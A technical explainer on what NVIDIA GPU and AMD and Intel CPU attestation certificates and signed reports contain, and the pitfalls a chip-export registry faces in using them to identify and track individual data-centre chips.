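# What GPU and CPU device certificates record, and what chip governance would have to add

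## Device certificates, signed reports and registry records

A device certificate is a chipmaker's signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a genuine chip with certain properties. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel issue these certificates for many of the graphics processors (GPUs) and central processors (CPUs) they sell to data centres. They built the system for cloud customers who, before sending private data to a rented machine, want proof that it contains a genuine chip running unaltered firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. This field is called confidential computing.

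The same certificates interest people who work on chip governance, meaning the control of advanced AI chips through export licences, registries and inspections. A government that licenses the export of a chip would like to know what later happened to it, and proof of what the chip is seems a useful starting point.

### An example server

Take a hypothetical server with eight GPUs and two CPUs, which a company in the United States sells to a data centre in Malaysia. The layout is an ordinary one. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined the security of NVIDIA's H100 GPU on a machine with eight H100s and two AMD CPUs. Whoever keeps a registry of such servers has to answer these questions for each of the ten chips:

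- Is it genuine?
- What model is it?
- Which unit is it, out of all the units of that model?
- Who owns it?
- Who uses it, and for what?
- Where is it?
- Is it still in service?

### How a chip proves what it is

The proof uses a pair of keys, which are two large, mathematically related numbers. The chip keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature was made with the private key, but cannot use the public key to make one. A certificate links a public key to a description of its holder, and the issuer signs the two together.

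Suppose the registry's verifier (the party or service that does the checking) examines one of the eight GPUs, an H100. The steps below mostly follow Gu and colleagues, who pieced the process together from patents, driver code and intercepted messages because NVIDIA has published only outlines of it. Some details inside the chip may differ from their account.

1. In the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret Device Identity Key into fuses on the GPU. Each GPU gets a different one, and NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key.
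2. At start-up, the GPU takes measurements of its firmware. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of code or a setting. The GPU mixes the fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs the public half with the Device Identity Key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its device identity, and NVIDIA's driver software supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. Each carries the public key that checks the signature on the one below, so the chain climbs from this one GPU to NVIDIA's root key. The verifier discards the root certificate that arrived and uses its own copy, since a tampered driver could otherwise supply a counterfeit root with a counterfeit chain beneath it.
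4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after a key leaked. The possible answers, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, are "good", "revoked" and "unknown".
5. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a fresh random number. The GPU places the nonce in a report together with its measurements and signs the whole with the attestation key. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI on protected CPUs and GPUs, includes this step in its account of the same exchange.
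6. The verifier checks the signature on the report, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

A registry needs the nonce to verify that a report is recent. Without it, the operator in Malaysia could save eight good reports in January, ship the GPUs to another country in February and keep sending the January reports for years. The registry also has to choose the nonce itself, because an outsider can't verify a report's date from a nonce the operator made. In its 2026 instructions for the switches that connect its GB200 systems, NVIDIA makes the 256-bit nonce optional. If the caller leaves it out, the baseboard management controller, a small computer for remote administration that belongs to the operator, generates one.

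Revocation answers have a similar but smaller weakness. The sample answer in NVIDIA's documentation is valid for one day, and the sample command that fetches it omits the nonce, so an operator who forwarded such answers to a registry could reuse one until it expired. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in its verification results, includes one that shows whether the nonce in a revocation answer matches the one in the request, at least for the certificates behind the firmware reference values. A registry can avoid the problem by contacting the status service directly and including a nonce.

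The standard vocabulary for these exchanges comes from *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The chip is the attester and its report is evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. An export authority would be a relying party and would have to decide whether to run its own verifier or trust someone else's. In the set-up that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier runs in a protected virtual machine on the same server as the GPU. That suits a tenant who controls the virtual machine. A registry in another country would want its own verifier to issue the nonce and receive the signed report.

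### Three places where a fact can stand

A fact about one of the ten chips can appear in its certificate, in a report the chip signs on request, or in a registry record someone writes about it. The three differ in who vouches for the fact, when it was true, and who could falsify it.

The chipmaker signs the certificate and can vouch only for what it knew at the time. In the factory, NVIDIA can attest that a GPU is its own product and of a certain model, but it cannot identify a buyer in Malaysia who has not yet placed an order. Forging a certificate would require the maker's signing key or its cooperation, and any change the server's owner made to the certificate would invalidate the signature.

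The owner can show a genuine certificate for a chip that is somewhere else. AMD runs a public download service for its CPU certificates, and according to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a caller needs only the product family and the chip's hardware ID to obtain one. A certificate is therefore no evidence that the person presenting it has the chip.

A registry also cannot tell from the dates on an AMD certificate when AMD made the chip. AMD generates a new certificate at each request, so the start date shows roughly when somebody asked for it. In the example on the IETF page, the request went out on 16 April 2025 and the certificate's validity began on 15 April, because AMD backdates the start by a day to allow for differences between clocks.

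Parties other than the maker can issue certificates for a chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, has a draft specification under which a data-centre operator, or a tenant who leases the device, signs a certificate for the device's key. The operator first uses the maker's certificate to check that the device is authentic. After that, its verifiers can trust the operator's root key instead of the maker's. A registry that accepted such a certificate would be relying on the operator's claims, so the software must check which root key a certificate chain ends in before relying on a fact.

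A signed report gives the chip's state at the moment of the challenge and shows that whatever answered holds the private key. The maker's certificate is the reason to trust that key. NVIDIA's design assumes a hostile host. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the attacker may control the operating system, remove the GPU from the machine or load different firmware onto it. A registry should make similar assumptions about an owner with something to hide. The threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the silicon, and anyone who copied the private key could sign reports without the chip. It also excludes refusals to respond. An operator can block the exchange, and nobody outside can tell whether the GPU is dead or disconnected.

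Signed reports also don't show where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's mechanism covers the device's identity, firmware and configuration, but not the machine's location. The operator could forward the registry's nonce to a GPU in another building and return the signed answer. Ten separate reports also don't show that the ten chips share one server. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a system that places the GPUs' report inside the Intel CPU's signed report so that a single proof covers both and neither part can be swapped afterwards.

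A registry record is an entry kept outside the chip that attaches a fact to the chip's unique identifier. It can include the owner's name, the site, the customer and the declared use. Whoever made the entry vouches for it. The entry is at best true on the day it is made, and it can become false without any dishonesty, for example if the Malaysian company sells the server and nobody updates the record. Making a false entry takes no cryptographic skill. The registry may sign its entries, but the signature only establishes who wrote them.

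A registry can check its record against the chip when both contain the same fact. If the record lists an H100 but the certificate chain belongs to a different model, either the record is wrong or someone has replaced the GPU. The registry can't check the owner's name this way, because the chip doesn't record it.

A registry can't use revocation status to determine whether a GPU is still in service, because revocation reflects only the maker's judgement on the certificate. A GPU that its owner crushed last year still has a "good" certificate unless NVIDIA has revoked it. The Open Compute Project also distinguishes revocation from what it calls deactivation. Some keys depend on the firmware, so a firmware change produces a new key, and the old key's certificate stops matching until the old firmware is restored. The H100's attestation key is one of these, so a registry that used it as the GPU's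 permanent identifier would lose track of the GPU after an ordinary firmware update.

### Four things called a serial number

To attach a record to a chip, the registry needs a value unique to that chip. "Serial number" would be an ambiguous name for it, because at least four different values go by that term or are easily mistaken for one that does.

| Value | Where it stands | What it is for | Example |
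|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate's own serial number | In the certificate | Looking up whether the issuer has revoked the certificate | 860BEA704EB340D4 in a sample NVIDIA query; 0 on every AMD chip certificate |
| Identifier in the subject field | In the certificate | Naming the holder of the key | "SEV-VCEK" on every AMD chip certificate |
| Stored serial number | In the board's memory | Inventory by software | 1560220011008 in an NVIDIA guide |
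| Printed serial number | On a sticker | Inspection by eye or barcode reader | Matches the stored number on NVIDIA boards |

The AMD entries come from AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). A registry cannot use the certificate's "Serial Number" field to tell AMD CPUs apart, because the field is 0 for every chip. If the registry used that field as its database key, it would either reject a server's second AMD CPU as a duplicate or overwrite the first CPU's entry, and the same would happen with every AMD CPU registered afterwards, whoever owned it. The subject field is also identical for every chip. The hardware ID does differ between CPUs, and AMD places it in an extension, an extra field further down the certificate. It is 64 bytes long on the CPU families that AMD calls Milan, Genoa and Siena, and 8 bytes from the Turin family onwards.

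The GPU records would fail differently. If the American exporter copied the eight sticker numbers onto the shipping papers while the registry's software filed each GPU under its certificate's serial number, every entry would be distinct and the database would appear correct. But an inspector in Malaysia who typed in a sticker number would find nothing, because the certificate's serial number identifies the certificate and appears nowhere on the board. The inspector may well report a GPU as smuggled when it is already in the registry.

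The serial number printed on a GPU or stored in it may not be unique to that GPU. NVIDIA (2023), in a guide to finding serial numbers, shows the sticker on the rear plate of an H100 and explains how to read the stored number with a command-line tool, nvidia-smi, or through the server's management controller. In the manual for that tool, NVIDIA describes the serial number as globally unique but also warns that several GPUs on one board may share it. These statements can both be true only if the number identifies a board. In the 2023 guide, the same number, 0321719078904, appears for a baseboard and for a GPU mounted on it. That may be a placeholder, but a programmer who tested a registry on the sample data would not notice the difference between a baseboard's serial number and a GPU's.

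The manual offers two better values for identifying a single GPU, a universally unique identifier (UUID) and a 64-bit Per Device Identifier. The UUID does not match any label on the board, so an inspector cannot read it by eye. The tool also displays all these values as unsigned plain text on a computer the operator controls, so the operator could alter what appears. Stickers are even easier to tamper with, and moved stickers have deceived inspectors at least once.

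A workable record therefore uses an identifier signed by the maker as its key and stores the other numbers as cross-references. Someone has to link these numbers to the identifier while the chip is answering a challenge and its sticker is visible, ideally before the server leaves the United States. No signature covers the link, so the registry should also record who made it and when.

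## What an NVIDIA GPU certificate and report contain

For each of the eight GPUs in the example server, the best NVIDIA-signed identifier is the public half of the Device Identity Key, which is in the fourth of the GPU's five certificates. The certificates above it cover larger groups of chips, and the one below it can change with the firmware. The signed report mostly describes firmware and configuration. Some facts that seem ready to use in a registry, such as a plain model name, come from the results that NVIDIA's verification service issues after checking the certificates and the report.

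### The certificate chain, from the root down

Gu and colleagues extracted the chain from an H100, which belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation:

| Level | Certificate | Signer | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | NVIDIA's root key, which signs its own certificate | NVIDIA |
| 2 | Model | NVIDIA's root key | A product |
| 3 | Provisioner | NVIDIA's key for that product | The issuer that gives GPUs their identities |
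| 4 | Device identity | The provisioner's key | One GPU |
| 5 | Attestation | The GPU's own Device Identity Key | One GPU running particular firmware |

Some of the GPU's firmware arrives with NVIDIA's driver package, so even a driver update may be enough to change the fifth certificate.

Gu and colleagues explain what each certificate is for but don't describe its fields. NVIDIA documents its network devices more fully, and their certificate chains suggest what the upper levels of a GPU chain contain. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* covers a switch tray, a unit that holds network switches in a rack and keeps its identity key in a separate security chip. In the tray's chain, level 1 is NVIDIA's root, level 2 covers the type of device, level 3 belongs to a provisioning facility, and level 4 certifies the key that signs reports. The names in NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* fit this pattern.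 A level 2 certificate there is named "NVIDIA VR NVL Switch Tray Identity", and the names of the level 3 certificates beneath it end in "ICA01" and "ICA02".

If the GPU's provisioner certificate works the same way, a registry could use it to learn roughly where NVIDIA gave the GPU its identity (the factory or production line), but not where the GPU went afterwards. A registry should also test whether different products, such as the H100 and H200, share a model certificate, because it could not use a shared certificate to tell them apart.

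The chains differ in length. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes six levels for a current network card. Levels 1 to 3 come with the card's software image, and NVIDIA writes level 4 into protected memory during manufacturing. The card generates levels 5 and 6 each time it starts. Level 5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and of the first piece of replaceable firmware, and level 6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the same six levels for another network device.

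On the H100, the switch tray and both network devices, the level 4 certificate, counting from the root, is the first to identify the individual unit. Software that instead took the second-to-last certificate would find the right one on an H100 but a firmware-dependent one on a ConnectX-8. Gu and colleagues examined only the H100, so whoever writes the registry's software should confirm the level on a GPU from the newer Blackwell generation before relying on it.

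Two quirks matter if the registry also covers network cards. The ConnectX-8 has several numbered slots for certificate chains, and a customer can put its own chain in any slot except slot 0, which holds NVIDIA's, so a registry should ask for slot 0. (NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* rules out certificates from anyone but NVIDIA on the external security chips that guard start-up on some of its hardware.) Both network devices also store their firmware hashes under an identification code that the relevant standard reserves for a different data structure. NVIDIA acknowledges this, but a standard parser may misread the field.

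### Which value identifies the GPU

Software that checks NVIDIA GPUs reports at least two values that could serve as a unique identifier. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists both for the H100s Google rents out. One is the UEID (universal entity identifier), which Google describes as a unique device identifier. The other, `l4_serial_number`, is the serial number of the certificate at the fourth level of the chain. That should be the device identity certificate, counting from the root.

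Google lists the UEID and the certificate serial number separately, so a registry shouldn't assume they are equal. Neither Google's page nor NVIDIA's list of claims explains how the verifier obtains the UEID or connects either value to the serial number on the board, so it is unclear whether either matches the board's number. Someone could check an individual H100 by opening it and comparing the numbers, but a registry doesn't need the answer if it links all three values at registration.

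A hash of the public key in the device identity certificate would make a better database key than either number. The public key comes from the silicon, whereas a certificate serial number would change if NVIDIA ever issued another certificate for the same GPU. Certificate serial numbers are also unique only within one issuer, so if NVIDIA runs several provisioners for its GPUs, as it does for switch trays, the registry would have to store the issuer's name alongside the number.

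### What the GPU signs

The report is the standard measurement response from version 1.1 of SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for asking a device about its identity and firmware. Besides the nonce, it contains 64 measurement records and a block of identifying data. Each record contains a code for the measurement format, a size and a hash of one measured component. Gu and colleagues call the identifying data opaque because manufacturers choose its layout under SPDM.

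A verifier uses the driver and VBIOS identifiers in the signed report to choose the right reference values. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for the driver package and one for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the board. The verifier downloads the pair that matches the identifiers.

The manifests' names include the product codes used to match a report to a manifest. A driver manifest is named, for example, NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_550.90.07, where GH100 is the code for the Hopper chip and 550.90.07 is the driver version. IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* gives a VBIOS example, NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001. The "1010_0200" appears to be a board code, since NVIDIA's product brief for the plug-in card version of the H100, in a copy on Manuals.plus, lists the product as P1010 SKU 200. If that reading is right, a registry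 could tell the plug-in H100 from other versions of the chip by the VBIOS manifest that its report matches, but every card of that version would have the same code.

"Driver version" is a misleading name for what the GPU measures. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver on the host machine. The reply explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The driver program itself runs on the CPU, and NVIDIA's check does not cover it directly. A registry can use a passing report that lists "550.90.07" to identify which firmware the GPU received, but not to determine whether the operator altered the software around the GPU, including the software that collected the report.

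The network cards' reports are again better documented than the GPUs'. Version 1.2.0 of NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists 51 records, 32 of them reserved. Record 17 gives the maker and model codes that a computer uses to recognise the card. Record 50, which NVIDIA uses for debugging, includes 64 bits of the ECID, a unique number for the chip, so a signed report from such a card identifies the unit directly. Versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.0 lack that record. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's records only as hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, so for a GPU the registry should take the unit's identity from the certificate chain.

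### What NVIDIA's service adds

NVIDIA runs an online verification service that checks a GPU's report and certificates and returns signed statements called claims. Some claims repeat values from the report or certificates, and others are NVIDIA's conclusions about them. The table shows where a registry would find each item.

| Item | Kind | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provisioner | Certificate | Product and issuer |
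| Device identity public key | Certificate | One GPU |
| Serial number of the device identity certificate | Certificate | One certificate, and through it one GPU |
| Attestation public key | Certificate | One GPU with particular firmware |
| Firmware ID | Certificate and report | Firmware behind the attestation key |
| Nonce | Report | Proof that the report is fresh |
| Driver and VBIOS identifiers | Report | Firmware packages |
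| 64 measurement records | Report | Hashes of firmware and configuration |
| `hwmodel` | Service claim | GPU model |
| `ueid` | Service claim | One GPU |
| `oemid` | Service claim | Maker of the firmware |
| `secboot` and `dbgstat` | Service claim | Whether secure boot and debugging are on |
| `measres` | Service claim | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
| Certificate status | Service claim | Validity, expiry and revocation |
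| `x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis` | Service claim, optional, version 3.0 only | Connections from the GPU to switches inside the server |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-uuid` | Service claim, version 1.0 only | One GPU |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-manufacturer` | Service claim, version 1.0 only | Maker's name |

The last two rows show how changes in the claims format could break a registry. A registry that used `x-nvidia-gpu-uuid` as its database key under version 1.0 would not find that claim in versions 2.0 and 3.0. NVIDIA has deprecated the version 1 interface since release 1.5.0 of its verification software, according to package notes reproduced by Socket, a software-security company. For a GPU that passes, `measres` was "comparison-successful" in the version 1.0 online service and is "success" in the later versions, so software that looked for the old wording would treat every GPU that passes as a failure. The version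 numbers are also confusing, because NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3* describes an interface that returns claims in version 2.0. The registry should record the claims version with every result and keep the original report and certificates, so that it can rerun the check when the format changes.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence from conclusions more clearly. It is a draft format by authors from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it puts values from the device in one container and values the verifier produces in another. A registry could copy that layout whichever service it uses.

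Whoever signs a service's result can add facts that don't come from the chip. Google's result, for instance, lists the customer's project and the data centre's zone next to the GPU claims. Google can supply the project and zone because it runs the data centre. Someone who imports the result carelessly could store "zone" and "UEID" side by side as if the same party vouched for both.

### Reading the eight GPUs

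The registry can send the evidence to NVIDIA's service or run the verifier itself. *cgpu attest*, a third-party verification tool, supports both options. Running the verifier locally keeps the evidence away from NVIDIA. However, Intel, which has its own verification service, notes that a local NVIDIA verifier still needs NVIDIA's servers for reference manifests and revocation checks.

Assume that the registry runs its own verifier and the data centre in Malaysia supplies the evidence. The procedure extends the one for a single H100 to the whole server:

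1. **Request.** The registry generates a random nonce of 64 hexadecimal characters, the length that NVIDIA's service expects, and sends it to the data centre with a deadline. One nonce can serve all eight GPUs, because each signs with its own key.
2. **Collection.** Software on the server passes the nonce to each GPU through NVIDIA's driver and returns eight reports and eight certificate chains. The registry accepts only this raw material, never the operator's statement that the GPUs passed.
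3. **Chain, revocation and report checks.** The verifier makes these for each GPU just as it would for one. It also confirms that the firmware ID in the chain equals the one in the report, and reads the driver and VBIOS identifiers from the signed data.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier downloads the two manifests for each combination of driver and VBIOS, checks their signatures and revocation status, and compares the measurements with the values they allow.
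5. **Count.** The registry confirms that the eight device identity keys are all different and match the eight on record.

The count of distinct GPUs is easy to leave out. NVIDIA's service accepts a list of evidence from several GPUs, so an operator who had sold one of the eight could include another GPU's evidence twice. Every item would be genuine, so the registry would detect the duplicate only by comparing the keys.

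If the registry uses NVIDIA's service instead, it receives one overall result and a separate set of claims for each GPU. NVIDIA links the two by putting a digest of the claims in the overall result. The registry needs to keep both, because the overall result doesn't contain the identifiers, and an overall "false" doesn't identify the GPU that failed.

A registry should refuse the operator's own verdict because NVIDIA's verifier program has an option, `--test_no_gpu`, that lets a developer test it on a machine without a GPU by using built-in sample data. A screenshot of a successful run would therefore prove very little. Even an honest printout lacks the GPU identity that a registry needs. *Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py*, a printout of a complete check that clauverjat posted in August 2024, shows the driver version, the VBIOS version and a series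 of passed checks, but it identifies the GPU only as "GPU 0", its position in that machine.

For each GPU, the registry should copy these values into the record:

| When | Values |
|---|---|
| Once, at registration | Fingerprint of the device identity public key; issuer and serial number of the device identity certificate; UEID; model; the certificates themselves; board serial number and the name of whoever read it |
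| At every reading | Date; nonce; original report; driver and VBIOS versions; secure-boot and debug status; revocation answers; result of the comparison; versions of the verifier and the claims |

The registry also has to decide how to treat a certificate on hold, a revocation that the issuer can lift. NVIDIA's verifier rejects manifests with such a certificate by default, but an operator can set it to continue, in which case the service attaches a warning to its claims. A sensible policy would be to store the warning and repeat the check later, since a hold on a manifest's certificate concerns NVIDIA's reference file, not the GPU in Malaysia.

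### Which GPUs and operating modes allow this

As of late 2026, the procedure is available for Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs. *cgpu attest* lists the H100, H200, B100, B200 and GB200 as supported. NVIDIA's own list of claims is out of date, and its architecture check still includes only Hopper and the generation before it, Ampere. Ampere's inclusion is not good evidence that a registry could read an Ampere GPU such as the A100, because NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on GPUs with Hopper. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* also describes a dedicated security processor that starts Hopper and Blackwell GPUs differently from Ampere ones.

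The GPU also has to be in the right mode. Google's documentation lists three: ON, OFF and DEVTOOLS, a developer setting that imitates ON but disables the protections. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on an AMD or Intel CPU, and a change of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets. If the Malaysian data centre normally runs its GPUs with the mode off, a reading through a protected virtual machine would interrupt its customers' work. Kostal and colleagues' draft also allows a GPU to respond "out of band", over a management connection, for checks on the infrastructure. Their format labels each result with its purpose, so that nobody can pass off a result from one kind of check as a result from the other. A registry that wants monthly readings would cause far less disruption by taking them out of band.

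Reading eight GPUs together is harder than reading one. The confidential mode on Gu and colleagues' machine did not support several GPUs at once, so they assigned a single GPU to a protected virtual machine. Google's Confidential Space service has the same limit. NVIDIA has a separate mode, PPCIE, for several GPUs that communicate through switches inside one server. On Blackwell, the confidential mode covers systems with several GPUs and encrypts the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A remote party checks the Blackwell GPU's report together with a signed report from the Intel CPU. On older set-ups, the registry can read the eight H100s one after another. But that takes longer and gives a dishonest operator time to move a GPU between servers, so the count of distinct keys is weaker evidence of what was in one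 machine at one moment.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports that many rented GPUs give an ordinary tenant no access to the vendor's check, and proposes recognising the hardware by timing its memory instead. On a B200, which joins two pieces of silicon, the measurements showed a delay of 15.5 nanoseconds for crossing from one to the other. The method also produced distinct patterns for an H200 and for a V100, which predates the Ampere generation. It could help an inspector check the claimed model of a GPU that cannot sign a report, but a registry would still need a maker-signed key to establish which unit it was.

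### When an honest GPU fails the check

A failed comparison does not prove tampering, as NVIDIA learned with a repair mechanism for some Hopper GPUs. These GPUs use HBM3, fast memory in the same package as the processor, connected to it through many parallel channels. When a channel is faulty, NVIDIA's diagnostic software can permanently switch it off by blowing fuses in the GPU, so the customer can keep using the GPU instead of sending it back.

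The GPU's measurements include the fuses, so the repair changes its report. According to NVIDIA's advisory, driver versions before 550.127.05 did not accept this change as legitimate. A repaired GPU on an older version failed with a measurement mismatch, just as a GPU with altered firmware would. The advisory's title gives the affected range as 550.0 to 550.90.12, but its list also includes 550.113, so a registry should use the fixed version, 550.127.05, as the cutoff.

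These drivers were in ordinary use. Gu and colleagues ran one of their virtual machines on 550.54.15, and clauverjat's GPU passed every check on 550.90.07, both of which are on the list. The fault only affected GPUs that had undergone a memory repair, so clauverjat's GPU had presumably never had one. Testing a few new GPUs before the registry opened would not have revealed the fault.

Suppose all eight GPUs pass in the United States, on driver 550.90.12. A year later in Malaysia, two of them develop memory faults and the operator runs the repair. At the next reading, six pass and the two repaired ones fail. An official who knew nothing about the repair would see two GPUs that passed at export and failed abroad, and might well open an investigation.

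The two GPUs still have valid certificate chains, unrevoked certificates, and correct signatures and nonces. The registry can therefore confirm that they are the same two GPUs, but not whether they are running approved firmware. It should store identity and firmware status as separate results, because a single "failed" would discard the proof of identity, which an export authority cares about most.

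To test whether the repair is the cause, the registry can require the operator to install driver 550.127.05 or later and repeat the challenge, which a repaired GPU should pass. The registry shouldn't accept the advisory as an explanation, since a dishonest operator could cite it too. The advisory doesn't list which of the 64 records the repair changes, and the claims that listed the mismatched records exist only in version 1.0. If the registry keeps the original reports, it can check for itself whether the two GPUs differ from the reference in the same records.

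NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises that if a certificate in the GPU's chain has been revoked, users should stop using the device or software and get a replacement. A chain may also fail its signature check because the verifier is missing a root certificate file, and the first remedy is to reinstall NVIDIA's software. If the registry's verifier were missing that file, every GPU it checked would fail on the same day, including those whose owners had changed nothing.

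## What AMD and Intel server CPU certificates contain

A registry can list each of the eight GPUs under its public key, because NVIDIA's Device Identity Key stays the same when the firmware changes. But an AMD CPU signs with a key that depends on its firmware, so the registry has to use the hardware ID in the certificate instead. Two Intel CPUs in one server share an identity that belongs to the server, which the owner can replace through a setting in the start-up menu.

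### The fields in AMD's chip certificate

AMD's certificate supports SEV-SNP, a technology that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the operator of the host computer cannot read it. The certified key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). A security processor inside the CPU derives this key from a secret unique to the chip and from the firmware's security version numbers, which AMD raises when it fixes a vulnerability. If one of those numbers changes, the key changes too.

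AMD's specification lists the fields below. "SPL" stands for security patch level, AMD's term for a security version.

| Field | Content | What a registry learns |
|---|---|---|
| `structVersion` | 0 on Milan, Genoa and Siena; 1 on Turin | Which fields to expect |
| `productName` | Family and silicon revision, such as "Milan-B0" | CPU family |
| `hwID` | 64 bytes on older families, 8 bytes from Turin | Which CPU it is |
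| `blSPL` | Security version of the boot loader | Firmware state |
| `teeSPL` | Security version of the security processor's operating system | Firmware state |
| `snpSPL` | Security version of the SEV-SNP firmware | Firmware state |
| `ucodeSPL` | Security version of the microcode, the CPU's lowest-level code | Firmware state |
| `fmcSPL` | Security version of a further component, FMC; Turin only | Firmware state |
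| Public key | A 384-bit elliptic-curve key | How to check reports with these security versions |
| Expiry date | Seven years after AMD issued the certificate | Nothing about the chip's age |

The certificate doesn't include the CPU's model number. AMD sells Milan CPUs under many model numbers, with different core counts and prices, so a registry that needs the exact model has to take it from the invoice or the label.

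AMD's Siena CPUs use Genoa's root and intermediate certificates, so software that read a CPU's family from the certificate issuer's name would record a Siena as a Genoa.

Turin changed the format number, added the `fmcSPL` field and shortened the hardware ID. AMD calls the shorter ID a Public Serial Number, but it is random and doesn't indicate when AMD made the chip. It is also different from the certificate's serial number. A registry that covers several generations should store the hardware ID in a variable-length field.

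### One AMD CPU, many certificates

To request a certificate, the verifier reads the hardware ID and the reported security versions from the CPU's signed report and puts them in a web request to AMD. For a Milan CPU, the path looks like this (the version numbers are invented):

`vcek/v1/Milan/{hardware ID}?blSPL=4&teeSPL=0&snpSPL=20&ucodeSPL=210`

A request for a Turin CPU also includes `fmcSPL`.

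Each VCEK can verify only reports with exactly the security versions from which the CPU derived that key, according to *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024), a draft standard from Google that expired in June 2025. If the verifier fetches the certificate for the right chip but the wrong versions, a genuine report will fail the signature check and look like a forgery.

If a request leaves out a firmware version, AMD's certificate service treats it as zero and returns a properly signed certificate for firmware that the CPU has probably never run. The sample request on the IETF page about the service doesn't include any versions, so a developer who copied it would get a valid certificate that didn't match the report.

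AMD allows values from 0 to 255 for the microcode and from 0 to 127 for every other component, so one Milan CPU could have certificates for about 537 million combinations, and one Turin CPU for about 69 billion. Each combination has its own key, and even two certificates for the same key can have different dates. A registry that identified CPUs by certificate or public key would therefore create a second record for the same CPU after its first security update. The hardware ID is the same in all of a CPU's certificates.

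An operator can even change the signing key without installing an update. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a host command that sets the security versions the CPU reports. The signing key has to match the reported versions, so it changes when the operator changes them.

Customers can also fetch certificates for security versions that AMD has not released yet, so an update doesn't have to wait for a new certificate. (Elsewhere, the same specification lists a version above the latest one as an error, so a developer should test which rule the service follows.) A certificate with high security versions is therefore no evidence that the CPU has the latest fixes; showing that requires a fresh report signed with the matching key.

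AMD's revocation list can withdraw the intermediate certificate for a whole product, but it apparently can't single out one stolen or compromised CPU. A standard revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD's chip certificates all share the same serial number. AMD's specification also doesn't permit the intermediate key that signs the chip certificates to sign revocation lists. A registry therefore shouldn't treat a CPU's absence from the list as evidence that it hasn't been stolen or compromised.

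### AMD's certificate for cloud providers

Makers' certificates generally contain nothing about the customer. AMD has one exception. A cloud company that enrols with AMD can load a second key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), into its CPUs, and the certificate for that key names the company. AMD signs this certificate, unlike the certificates that owners can issue for their own devices.

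AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) covers the Milan and Genoa families. The VLEK certificate has the same fields for format version, product name and security versions as the chip certificate. It replaces the hardware ID with `csp_id`, text that identifies the cloud service provider. AMD takes it from the subject field of the certificate that the provider uses to log in to AMD's service.

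The VLEK comes from a 256-bit seed, which is different for each combination of provider and product. All of a provider's Milan CPUs with the same security versions therefore have the same VLEK, and the certificate can't be used to tell them apart.

#### Can the report still show the chip?

According to Glaze's account of the report format, an AMD attestation report signed with the provider's key (VLEK) can still contain the chip's identifier. The `SIGNING_KEY` field shows whether the CPU signed with the VLEK or with the chip's own key (VCEK). The identifier goes in the `CHIP_ID` field, which is filled in only if a separate setting, `MASK_CHIP_KEY`, is off.

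AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) also covers chip key masking and the VLEK separately. The masking setting's name suggests that it affects the chip's key and perhaps the signature, as well as the ID, so a registry should check the specification for exactly what the setting hides.

The ID in a VLEK report is weaker evidence, however. An attacker needs a CPU's own secret key to forge a VCEK report for it, but the VLEK is the same across a fleet, so an attacker who extracted it from one CPU could sign reports with the `CHIP_ID` of any other. In Glaze's format, the verifier must therefore file a VLEK-signed report under the provider and may keep the chip's ID only as one of the report's other values.

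It is also unclear whether the cloud provider knows the secret. Glaze describes the VLEK as derived from a secret "shared between AMD and a Cloud Service Provider". Taken literally, that would allow the provider to sign reports without using a CPU. But Glaze also says the key reaches the CPU encrypted under a wrapping key specific to that device, which would serve little purpose if the provider already had the secret. A registry that plans to accept VLEK reports should get a clear answer from AMD.

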